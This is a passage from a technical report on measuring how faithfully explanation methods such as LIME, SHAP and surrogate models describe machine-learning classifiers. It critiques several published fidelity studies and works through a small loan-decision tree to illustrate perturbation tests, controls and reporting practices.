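2. Find the range of values to which the explanation applies. LIME states a range for each feature. For SHAP, they collected the feature values whose SHAP values were close to the input's own, and took the lowest and highest.
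3. Make ten altered copies of the input, replacing each chosen feature with a random value either inside its range or just outside it.
4. Query the model and calculate the average relative change in its output.

With $m$ altered copies $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$, that average is

$$\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lvert f(x)-f(x'_i)\rvert}{f(x)}.$$

Explanation-supporting fidelity is $1-\Delta$ when the new values lie inside the ranges. A high score means that the output changes little where the explanation implies it should be stable. Explanation-contrary fidelity is $\Delta$ when the new values lie just outside the ranges, so a high score means that the output changes once the input crosses the boundary.

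The researchers used the tree to choose the tolerance for "close" in step 2, looking for the value that brought SHAP's ranges nearest to the thresholds on the tree's path. The best tolerance was 100% of the input's SHAP value for breast cancer, 10% for diabetes and 50% for Adult. They then used 50%, roughly the average, for every classifier. The best tolerance varied so much among the three trees that the average is a doubtful guide for a model nobody can inspect.

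| Dataset | Explainer | Supporting, tree | Supporting, XGBoost | Contrary, tree | Contrary, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | LIME | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | SHAP | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer | LIME | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Adult census | LIME | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Adult census | SHAP | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
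| All three regression datasets | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SHAP had higher contrary fidelity than LIME on two of the three classification datasets when the model was a tree, but LIME's was higher on all three when the model was XGBoost. This could mean that SHAP describes XGBoost less well, but narrow SHAP ranges would produce the same pattern. A value just outside a narrow range is still close to the original, so the output will hardly change, however well SHAP describes the model.

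XGBoost was also a less demanding black box than it sounds. For Adult, Boston housing and bike sharing, it consisted of 100 trees with one test each, so it only added up the effects of single features. The Boston model had 200 leaves in total, fewer than the decision tree meant to be the simple case, which had 344.

The regression results are the most troubling. Both explainers scored 1 and 0 on every dataset, for the trees and XGBoost alike. These scores mean only that the output didn't change, whether the new values were inside or outside the ranges. An explanation that named features at random could have scored the same. In phase 1, recall on the same three trees had ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, so the perturbation test missed differences that the path comparison had found.

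Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that the changes were too small to send an input to a different leaf. They also take the perfect supporting scores as a sign that the explanations' ranges are correct, but that doesn't follow if the output changes just as little outside those ranges. The suggested cause is also hard to reconcile with the Boston tree, which has nearly one leaf for each of its 354 training records. Replacing most of an input's features with random values from the same quarter of the data ought to reach a different leaf at least sometimes. Anyone who gets scores like these should first check that the altered inputs really differ from the originals.

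### Checking the tests on a tree

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used a decision tree to check whether perturbation tests work, rather than to tune one. It took explanations directly from the tree's decision paths, assumed that they had perfect fidelity, and checked whether they received perfect scores on four published metrics.

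They used two datasets, each with 52,000 synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels. The images contain circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one dataset and a textured one in the other. Each image's label is a number calculated from the number of each shape. For each dataset, they trained a regression tree on 50,000 images, treating every pixel as a feature, and scored explanations for the other 2,000. An explanation gave weight only to the pixels on the decision path, in proportion to an impurity measure.

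Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate both correlate the importance of the altered pixels with the change in output. Faithfulness estimate alters one region at a time, while faithfulness correlation, as the researchers describe it, lets the alterations accumulate. Region perturbation replaces regions from most to least important and averages the drop in output. Infidelity is the squared difference between the actual change in output and the change predicted by multiplying each pixel's importance by the size of its alteration.

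| Metric | Plain background | Textured background | Treated as perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 | 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.775 | 0.487 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86 million | 0 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. This conclusion assumes that an explanation taken from the path must get a perfect score, which there is good reason to doubt. Impurity weights measure how much each test sorted the training data, whereas the metrics measure how much the output changes when someone alters the input.

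Our applicant's case shows how much these can differ. Changing income, debt, employment and homeownership one at a time raises the score by 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0. The impurity weights on the path are almost exactly proportional to these changes, at 0.0625, 0.0225, 0 and 0. But the weights are positive, while faithfulness estimate normally counts a rise in the output as a negative effect of the original value. The correlation is therefore about −1.00, the worst possible score. If we keep the same tree and path but use the changes in average score as weights (−0.25, −0.15, 0 and 0), the correlation is 0.97. Given the average of 0.775, signs can't have been reversed for most of the images, but reversed signs may have lowered some of the scores.

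The infidelity results show the mismatch. The labels lie between −11/12 and 11/12, so no alteration can change the tree's output by more than 11/6. An explanation that gave every pixel zero importance would predict no change and have an infidelity of at most 3.4, whereas the supposedly perfect explanations averaged 5.99. Impurity weights are evidently on the wrong scale for this metric, and the textured backgrounds probably made this worse because blackening them changes more pixels by larger amounts. A few images also dominate the average. The worst scored 48 billion and accounts for over a quarter of the 86 million by itself.

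A perfect score for region perturbation isn't 1 either. An image with an output of 0 can't fall by more than 11/12, so even the best ranking would score below 1. Similarly, if we change our applicant's answers in the loan tree one after another and average the fall in the probability of refusal, the highest score any order can reach is 0.725. An evaluator would need to know the best achievable score for each image before calling 0.219 poor.

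The drop in the two correlations on textured backgrounds is better evidence against the metrics. Both sets of explanations came from paths in the same way, so one might expect similar scores. The likely cause is that black patches are normal on a black background but not on a textured one, although the two trees also differ and the impurity weights may suit one better. Region perturbation doesn't fit this account because it rose slightly, even though the paper describes all four metrics as significantly worse.

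The study also includes no bad explanations for comparison. A metric that gives a path explanation 0.3 could still be useful if it gave random pixels 0.0, while one that gives it 0.8 would be useless if random pixels also got 0.8. Scoring the path explanation and random pixels on the same tree would be a fairer test of a metric than requiring a perfect score.

### Exact scores for tree ensembles

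Part of the error in a perturbation test comes from sampling. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, eliminate it for models that add up many trees. Their measure is a squared version of the prediction gap, the expected change in output when random noise alters the features in a set $S$:

$$\mathrm{PG}^2(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x')-f(x))^2\bigr].$$

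The output of such a model is a sum of leaf values, one from each tree, so the expected square is a sum over pairs of leaves. Each term requires only the probability that the altered input reaches both leaves. If the noise affects each feature independently, that probability is a product with one factor per feature. The running time grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Suppose each named answer in the loan tree has a one in two chance of changing. The squared gap is then 0.32 for income alone, 0.3425 for income and debt, and 0.2225 for income and employment. No list scores higher than income and debt. The random changes include cases in which debt changes and income doesn't, so debt now adds to the score.

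Given the same running time as the exact calculation, ordinary random sampling was off by 6% to 16% for single trees and by 1% to 2% for models of up to 40 trees. That running time allowed 100 samples for the single trees trained on wine and housing data. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so with ten samples, as in the study by Velmurugan and colleagues, the error for an individual input would be about three times as large. Averaging over a dataset would remove much of this error.

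An exact score still depends on the kind of noise. Gajewski and colleagues built a ranking by repeatedly adding whichever feature most increased the squared gap, and compared it with SHAP's. On the larger wine model, a ranking built for small noise beat SHAP's by 0.024 to 0.013 when the test also used small noise. When the test used noise ten times as large, SHAP's ranking did better, scoring 0.221 to 0.192. SHAP also did better when they removed the top features and retrained the model. The method needs access to the model's trees, so it can help a lender whose model is too big to follow, but not an outside auditor who can only send queries.

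### When the explainer and the test do the same thing

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied two perturbation metrics to explanations of logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 datasets. They tested LIME, a query-based version of SHAP, and feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and uses the change in output as the attribution.

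They grouped the results by model accuracy. Average faithfulness estimates across the groups ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. (The published table reverses the signs so that lower is better.) Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well because it follows the same logic as the metric. If both replaced features one at a time with the same values, the attributions would equal the changes that the metric measures, and the correlation would be 1 by construction. The result therefore can't show that ablation describes the models better than SHAP does. LIME's settings may also have lowered its scores, since it used only 200 samples per explanation and a narrow kernel for datasets with 93 features on average.

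The other metric, selectivity, replaces features cumulatively in order of importance. The explainers' average selectivity never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group. An evaluator who used only this metric would have almost no basis for choosing an explainer, even though there was a clear winner on faithfulness estimate.

### A flat score and a random control

In an audit of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, replaced the top $k$ of 83 features with their averages and calculated

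$$F_k=1-\frac{\lvert f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\rvert}{\lvert f(x)\rvert},$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered input (they also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). These are the averages over 30 test cases:

| Model | Explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
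| Random forest | SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

XGBoost's score hardly changed however many features the researchers removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence: the model's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that removing features shifts them by about the same fraction, whichever features they are. But the scores would look the same if the model's predictions depended entirely on the top three features. Removing those three would have the full effect, and removing the other 79 would add nothing. In that case, XGBoost's explanations would be the best in the study rather than the least informative.

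The paper describes an $F_k$ near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives a score near 1 when the prediction stays the same. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average. The researchers take the resulting score of 0.984 as evidence that those features matter, when it suggests that they matter little. They also average this score with a measure of stability into an overall "Trust Score", which therefore rewards explanations whose top features have little effect.

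The last column depends very little on the explanation, because removing 82 of 83 features leaves almost nothing of the original input. SHAP and LIME have scores within 0.001 of each other there. The speed at which the score falls to that level matters more, and comparing it with the removal of random features would show whether XGBoost's flat line is good or bad. If removing any three features shifts the output by 38%, the explanations are no better than a random choice, but if removing random features has little effect, both explainers have found the features that matter.

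*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) includes such a control. The black box is an isolation forest that looks for fraud in card transactions. It splits the data at random in many trees and treats a record as suspicious if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. A method called ExIFFI explains the results by following a transaction's path through every tree. At each split, it credits the tested feature with the number of training records before the split divided by the number left on the transaction's branch. Adding up the credit over the hundreds of trees gives a single list of feature weights.

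Ozechi then replaced the top features with their median values from the training data. Replacing one top feature changed the anomaly score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random feature. With 20 features, the ratio fell to 12.2, because a larger random set is more likely to include important features. The changes were small, about 3.5% of the score for five features, so without the random comparison they might have looked like a failure.

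A random selection from 376 features is easy to beat. Replacing values with medians also tends to make any transaction look more normal, so a list of the transaction's most extreme values, chosen without using the model, might score well too. For an anomaly detector, that list would be a better control than random features.

Ozechi also used the same test to check whether explanations of the original forest carry over to forests retrained on newer data. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. About a quarter of the effect was lost even between models of the same kind, so a lender that retrains its model should generate new explanations and test them again.

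### Richer transparent models

A more realistic transparent model can reduce the gap to the black box that the perturbation tests are meant to bridge. One candidate is the neural additive model, which gives each feature its own small neural network and adds the networks' outputs.

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained such a model to rank search results using 100 features. They explained the documents it ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and compared the order of the features in each explanation with the order of the model's sub-scores. For the second-ranked documents, with 5,000 samples per explanation, rank-biased overlap was 0.19 for LIME, 0.20 for SHAP and 0.19 for random rankings. On a second measure of overlap, LIME scored 1.94, SHAP 1.96 and random rankings 1.93. The researchers' own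 variants of LIME, which sample the original feature values instead of ranges, scored about 2.4 on the second measure but were no better than random on the first.

This apparently large failure to carry over conflicts with Carmichael and Scheirer's finding that SHAP was almost perfect on neural networks with the same additive structure. A difference in the reference may explain the conflict. Adding 5 to one feature's sub-score and subtracting 5 from another's leaves every prediction unchanged but can completely reorder the features. SHAP measures each effect relative to its average, so these constants don't affect it. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues appear to use the raw sub-scores. Subtracting each sub-score's average first would show how much of the failure is real.

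Additive models also leave out interactions, which even the small loan tree has, so an evaluator could test an explainer on both kinds of model. Doing well on both would be better evidence than doing well on only one, but it still wouldn't prove that the explainer is faithful to a network that combines smooth curves with interactions among hundreds of features.

In that experiment the additive model was itself the model being explained. Another approach is to build a transparent counterpart to an existing black box. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, do this with case-based reasoning, which predicts an outcome from the most similar past cases. Their black box is an XGBoost model of flight delays. They take a weight $\omega_j$ for each feature from its parameters and rescale, so that the contributions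 for input $i$ add up to the prediction $\hat y_i$:

$$\phi_{ij}=\gamma_i\,x_{ij}\,\omega_j,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{\hat y_i}{\sum_j x_{ij}\,\omega_j}.$$

The rescaling makes the total correct whatever the weights are, so a correct total isn't evidence that the contributions are right. The weights are also the same for every input. If we code low income, high debt and no home as 0, as before, the formula attributes our applicant's entire score of 0.1 to long employment, which isn't on the path. Islam and colleagues support their baseline by deleting features and observing the effect on predictions, so it depends on another perturbation test. They also consider a functionally equivalent case-based model feasible for tree-based models but difficult for neural networks, where one is most needed.

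A transparent copy is most useful for testing explainers that work only from a model's outputs. If the copy and the black box give the same output on every altered input that LIME queries, LIME will produce the same explanation for both. The evaluator can check whether the two models agree on those inputs. If they do, any error in how LIME describes the variation in the copy's outputs is also an error about the black box. The copy's internal steps may still differ from the black box's, as they do between the original loan tree and the rebuilt one.

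## Reading the scores together and reporting them

Scoring an explanation in several ways often gives conflicting results. On the lender's own files, the surrogate that relies only on homeownership matches every decision the loan tree makes, so its label agreement is 100%. But homeownership isn't on any of the tree's decision paths, so the surrogate's recall and precision are zero. Both results are correct, because homeownership is only a proxy for income in those files.

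Averaging the two results to 50% would lose this information, because a surrogate that matched half the decisions and named half the right features would also score 50% but have a different problem.

### Comparing reasons as well as predictions

Evaluators cannot read how a black box reaches a prediction, so they cannot check a surrogate's reasons against it directly. The usual substitute, according to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), is to compare how the black box and the surrogate rank the features. Messalas and colleagues do this with Shapley values. In their procedure, as DFKI's catalogue describes it, the evaluator explains both models on the same inputs with the same explainer, takes the top $k$ features from each explanation, and averages the overlap between the two lists.

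Counting shared features ignores the size of the attributions. To take size into account, an evaluator can average the distance between the two sets of Shapley values instead:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\bigl(\phi^{f}(x_i),\,\phi^{g}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\phi^f$ and $\phi^g$ are the attributions for the black box and the surrogate, and $d$ is a distance such as Euclidean or cosine.

Either version can fail to catch the homeowner surrogate, depending on how the explainer fills in unknown features. Suppose that homeownership always matches income in the lender's files, that debt and employment are independent of income and of each other, and that both answers to every question are equally common. These are the Shapley values for our applicant:

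| How SHAP fills in unknown answers | Model | Income | Debt | Employment | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known answers | Loan tree | −0.325 | −0.1125 | +0.0375 | 0 |
| Independently of the known answers | Homeowner surrogate | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| From applicants with the same known answers | Loan tree | −0.15 | −0.125 | +0.025 | −0.15 |
| From applicants with the same known answers | Homeowner surrogate | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

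If SHAP fills in the answers independently, the leading features differ and the cosine between the two explanations is 0. If it draws them from similar applicants, income and homeownership are the top two features for both models, so the overlap is 100% and the cosine is 0.86. In these files, not owning a home implies a low income, so this second method credits homeownership even for the tree that never tests it.

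Independent filling is therefore the better choice for this comparison, even though it queries the models on low-income homeowners, who don't appear in the files. But label agreement on those invented applicants would also have shown that the surrogate is unfaithful, so much of what the Shapley comparison adds comes from querying more inputs. The comparison uses only the models' outputs, so it can't distinguish the original loan tree from the rebuilt one.

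The explainer's errors also affect the comparison. If LIME overlooks debt in both models, the two explanations will agree more closely because of that mistake. An evaluator can partly check for this by comparing LIME's explanation of the surrogate with the surrogate itself, which is transparent.

Counterfactuals depend less on an explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues describe generating counterfactuals from each model and treating similarity between them as a sign that the decision boundaries align. They cite *To trust or not to trust an explanation* for this, but that paper's prescriptivity score tests the surrogate's counterfactual on the black box instead of comparing two counterfactuals. Either method would show that the homeowner surrogate is unfaithful, because giving our applicant a home reverses the surrogate's decision but not the tree's.

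Counterfactuals give strong evidence because a single query can confirm whether a proposed change reverses the black box's decision, but comparing them covers less of a model's behavior. For example, a surrogate that uses only income has the same counterfactual as the tree, a higher income, so the comparison wouldn't reveal that the surrogate ignores debt. A model can also have several equally small counterfactuals, and two searches may return different ones. Trying each model's proposed change on the other model is therefore safer than comparing the two lists of counterfactuals.

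Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a model's behaviour away from the real data shouldn't affect an explanation's score, so they would object to any testing on low-income homeowners. They also point out that if a fidelity score is based on a synthetic neighbourhood, the explainer that minimises error on that neighbourhood wins by definition.

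Their own measure, AXE, needs neither synthetic inputs nor a true explanation. For each input, it takes the explanation's top $n$ features, finds the real records closest to the input on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for those records recover its prediction for the input. But in the lender's files, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that names only homeownership, because the tree declines everyone without a home. An explanation that names only income would score the same. AXE suits a reader who wants to predict decisions about familiar kinds of applicant, but it can't separate features that always occur together.

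Real data can produce similar ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways of ranking the columns of a relational database. In one case, a Shapley-based method and a method that learns which columns to mask ranked the columns differently (similarity 0.68) but had nearly the same fidelity scores. According to the study, different subsets of columns can have the same predictive power. Two explanations with equal fidelity scores may therefore give quite different reasons.

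### Fidelity to the model and fit to the data

A surrogate can also match a model closely and still miss what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025) shows this in *Faithful to What?* with a linearity score, the R² between a neural network and its best linear surrogate, computed over a whole dataset instead of a neighbourhood. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a baseline linear model fitted directly to the data.

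The first test used an artificial curve, $y=x\sin x$ plus noise. The network fitted it with an R² of 0.98, and the linearity score was −0.01, as it should be for a curve that no straight line can follow. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate copied the network well. The three models predicted the actual costs less evenly:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
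|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

Part of this result was inevitable because the baseline is already the best linear fit to the costs. A linear surrogate could hardly beat it, however well it copied the network. The surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, which is roughly enough to include the network's whole advantage over the baseline.

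It is more surprising that the surrogate did so much worse than the baseline. If both were least-squares fits on the same data, the gap of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems unlikely, so differences in how the models were trained or scored may explain some of the gap.

Eshbaugh then trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested it on the whole distribution.

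| Income group | Linearity score | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate copied the network about equally well in the middle and highest groups. Its price predictions were much less accurate than the network's in the middle group but more accurate in the highest. The linearity score therefore did not indicate which model to trust on prices.

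None of this counts against the surrogate as an explanation of the network. A faithful copy should reproduce the network's mistakes, so a surrogate that predicts prices better than the network must differ from it somewhere. Eshbaugh's finding matters when someone uses an explanation to learn about the world, such as what drives medical costs. An evaluator can prevent the confusion by reporting the surrogate's accuracy on real outcomes separately from its fidelity.

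### When measures favour different reasons

Other conflicts arise because the measures test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure groups related features into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and lists the factors with the largest values.

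In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of anything else. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the interacting factors. Suppose the notice has room for two reasons:

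| Test | Best pair of reasons |
|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5) |
| Largest effects when changed one at a time | Credit history (4) and credit use (4) |
| Largest effect when changed together | Delinquency and either credit history or credit use (7) |

Each test is sound, but no two choose the same pair, so the evaluator has to decide which claim suits the explanation's use. If the notice is meant to help applicants correct errors in their records, omitting credit use is a serious flaw, because correcting that one entry would lower the log odds by 4.

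Changing factors one at a time isn't always the right test either. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the test attributes no effect to either factor.

The rules on notices settle some of the choices. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation, which says that the reasons must relate only to factors the lender actually scored and that the notice may not leave out a principal reason. The first requirement resembles precision, and the second resembles recall.

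### Four combinations of scores

When prediction agreement and feature overlap disagree, which score is higher suggests what to check. For a transparent model, overlap means recall and precision against the decision path. For a black box, it means overlap with an explanation of the model, with the weaknesses described above.

| Prediction agreement | Feature overlap | Likely causes | Next check |
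|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation is good, or the test is easy | Score a constant surrogate and a fixed list of features |
| High | Low | A correlated feature stands in for the real one, the path contains redundant tests, or $k$ is too small | Break the correlation and query again, compute minimal sufficient reasons, and vary $k$ |
| Low | High | The features are right but their weights, signs or interactions are wrong | Compare the attributions' sizes, and fit a small tree to the same samples |
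| Low | Low | The neighbourhood is unsuitable, the samples are too few, or the software explained the wrong label | Check the effective sample size and the label, then run the explainer on a transparent model |

A surrogate with low agreement and high overlap is easy to construct. For example, $0.1+0.1\times\text{income}+0.05\times\text{debt}$ uses exactly the features on our applicant's path but declines everyone.

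Measures that check only the order and signs of the features also miss errors in the sizes of the weights. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Any explanation with two positive weights in the right order gets a perfect score, and it would still get one if the model's weights were 0.99 and 0.01.

"High" and "low" in this table are relative to what a constant surrogate and a random list of features would score.

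### A reporting procedure

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a standard card for reporting on explanation methods in medical devices. The first half of the card describes the method, its intended use, its limitations and how the evaluator validated it. The second half reports four kinds of result, in the order the researchers recommend testing them: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The card sets no pass marks, because they would depend on the application.

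The card is a good starting point, but for the measurements in this report, fidelity should come before plausibility. An evaluator who tests plausibility first could discard a faithful explanation of a flawed model, such as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier.

**Settings.** The report should state which output the explanation is about, how the evaluator chose the neighbourhood, how many samples it contains, and whether the surrogate was trained on any of them. For feature overlap, it should also give the number of top features compared ($k$), the rule for breaking ties, and the reference used for comparison.

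Whether a feature gets a nonzero value can depend on the reference. Suppose we calculate our applicant's Shapley values relative to one approved applicant, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, and choose someone with high income and short employment, who scores 0.6. Our applicant's high debt gets a value of −0.15 if that person has low debt, and zero if that person also has high debt. Shanklin and colleagues recommend a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. These two possible references are equally close to the threshold, so the evaluator should show the results for both.

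**Repetition.** LIME's samples are random, and so are SHAP's when there are too many features to try every combination. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* repeats each explanation 50 times and compares the features named in each pair of runs:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If one run returns income and debt and another returns income and employment, $J$ is 1/3. The average $J$ over all pairs of runs shows how much a reader can rely on the single explanation they receive.

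Stability needs its own line in the report, because a surrogate can be more or less stable than its fidelity suggests. *φ-Table* (2025) fitted surrogates to several datasets, with 20 replications each. On the aircraft noise and concrete strength data, the surrogates' coefficients were stable although their fidelity was only moderate. On the California housing data, fidelity was also moderate, but the coefficients were the least stable in the study.

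As controls, the evaluator should at least score a random ranking of the features and a surrogate that gives the same output for every input. These show what score to expect from an uninformative explanation on each measure. Rawal and colleagues note that an uninformative explanation scores about 0.5 on AXE but about 0 on a common perturbation measure, so the same score can mean different things on the two measures.

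A single control can't catch every failure. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) considers an explainer that draws one random list of weights and returns it for every input and every model. Because the list never changes, the explainer passes three of the paper's requirements for reliability, including stability under small changes to the input. It would fail a check that Lago and colleagues describe for neural networks. In that check, the evaluator scrambles the network's learned weights and explains the same input again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned. An explainer that drew new random weights each time would pass the scrambling check but fail the repetition test, so both are worth running.

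An average recall of 0.9 could mean that every explanation misses a tenth of the path features, or that nine in ten explanations are perfect and the rest miss everything. The second case is much worse for the people who get the bad explanations. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* uses box plots to show the spread across 100 inputs. An evaluator should also list the lowest-scoring inputs so that others can see what they have in common.

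When two methods are tested on the same inputs, the evaluator should compare their scores on each input. Fifty repetitions on each of 100 inputs give 5,000 scores but only 100 independent cases. The evaluator can average each method's scores on each input, subtract one method's average from the other's, and calculate a confidence interval from the 100 differences.

The same totals can lead to different conclusions, depending on how much the two methods' misses overlap. In the German credit comparison, LORE matched the black box's label for 185 of 200 people and the global tree for 176. If LORE's 15 misses were all among the global tree's 24, the methods differed on only nine people, all in LORE's favour, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.004. If they never missed the same person, they differed on 39 people, split 24 to 15 in LORE's favour, and the p-value is about 0.2. The published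 hit rates alone don't show how much the misses overlapped.

### The loan tree's report

These results are for the linear surrogate that best fits the tree's scores. The neighbourhood is all sixteen possible applicants, weighted equally, and the reference is each applicant's decision path. The fit uses no random sampling, so it does not need to be repeated.

| Measure | Fitted surrogate | Controls |
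|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 100% | 50% for a constant 0.5 |
| R² | 0.87 | 0.00 for a constant 0.5 |
| Cosine of the scores | 0.983 | 0.864 for a constant 0.5 |
| RMSE | 0.106 | 0.292 for a constant 0.5 |
| Largest error | 0.15, for eight applicants including ours | 0.40 for a constant 0.5 |
| Average recall at $k=2$, averaging over ties | 0.75 | 0.50 for random features, 0.75 for always naming income and debt |

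The surrogate predicts far better than a constant, but its choice of features is no better than a fixed list, because debt and employment are tied for every applicant. The surrogate describes the tree as a whole but gives little information about any one applicant.

We next fit a separate surrogate for each applicant. If we halve the weight of every other applicant for each answer that differs from theirs, all sixteen surrogates rank the two path features first, so average recall rises to 1. For our applicant, the error in the predicted score falls from 0.15 to 0.07.
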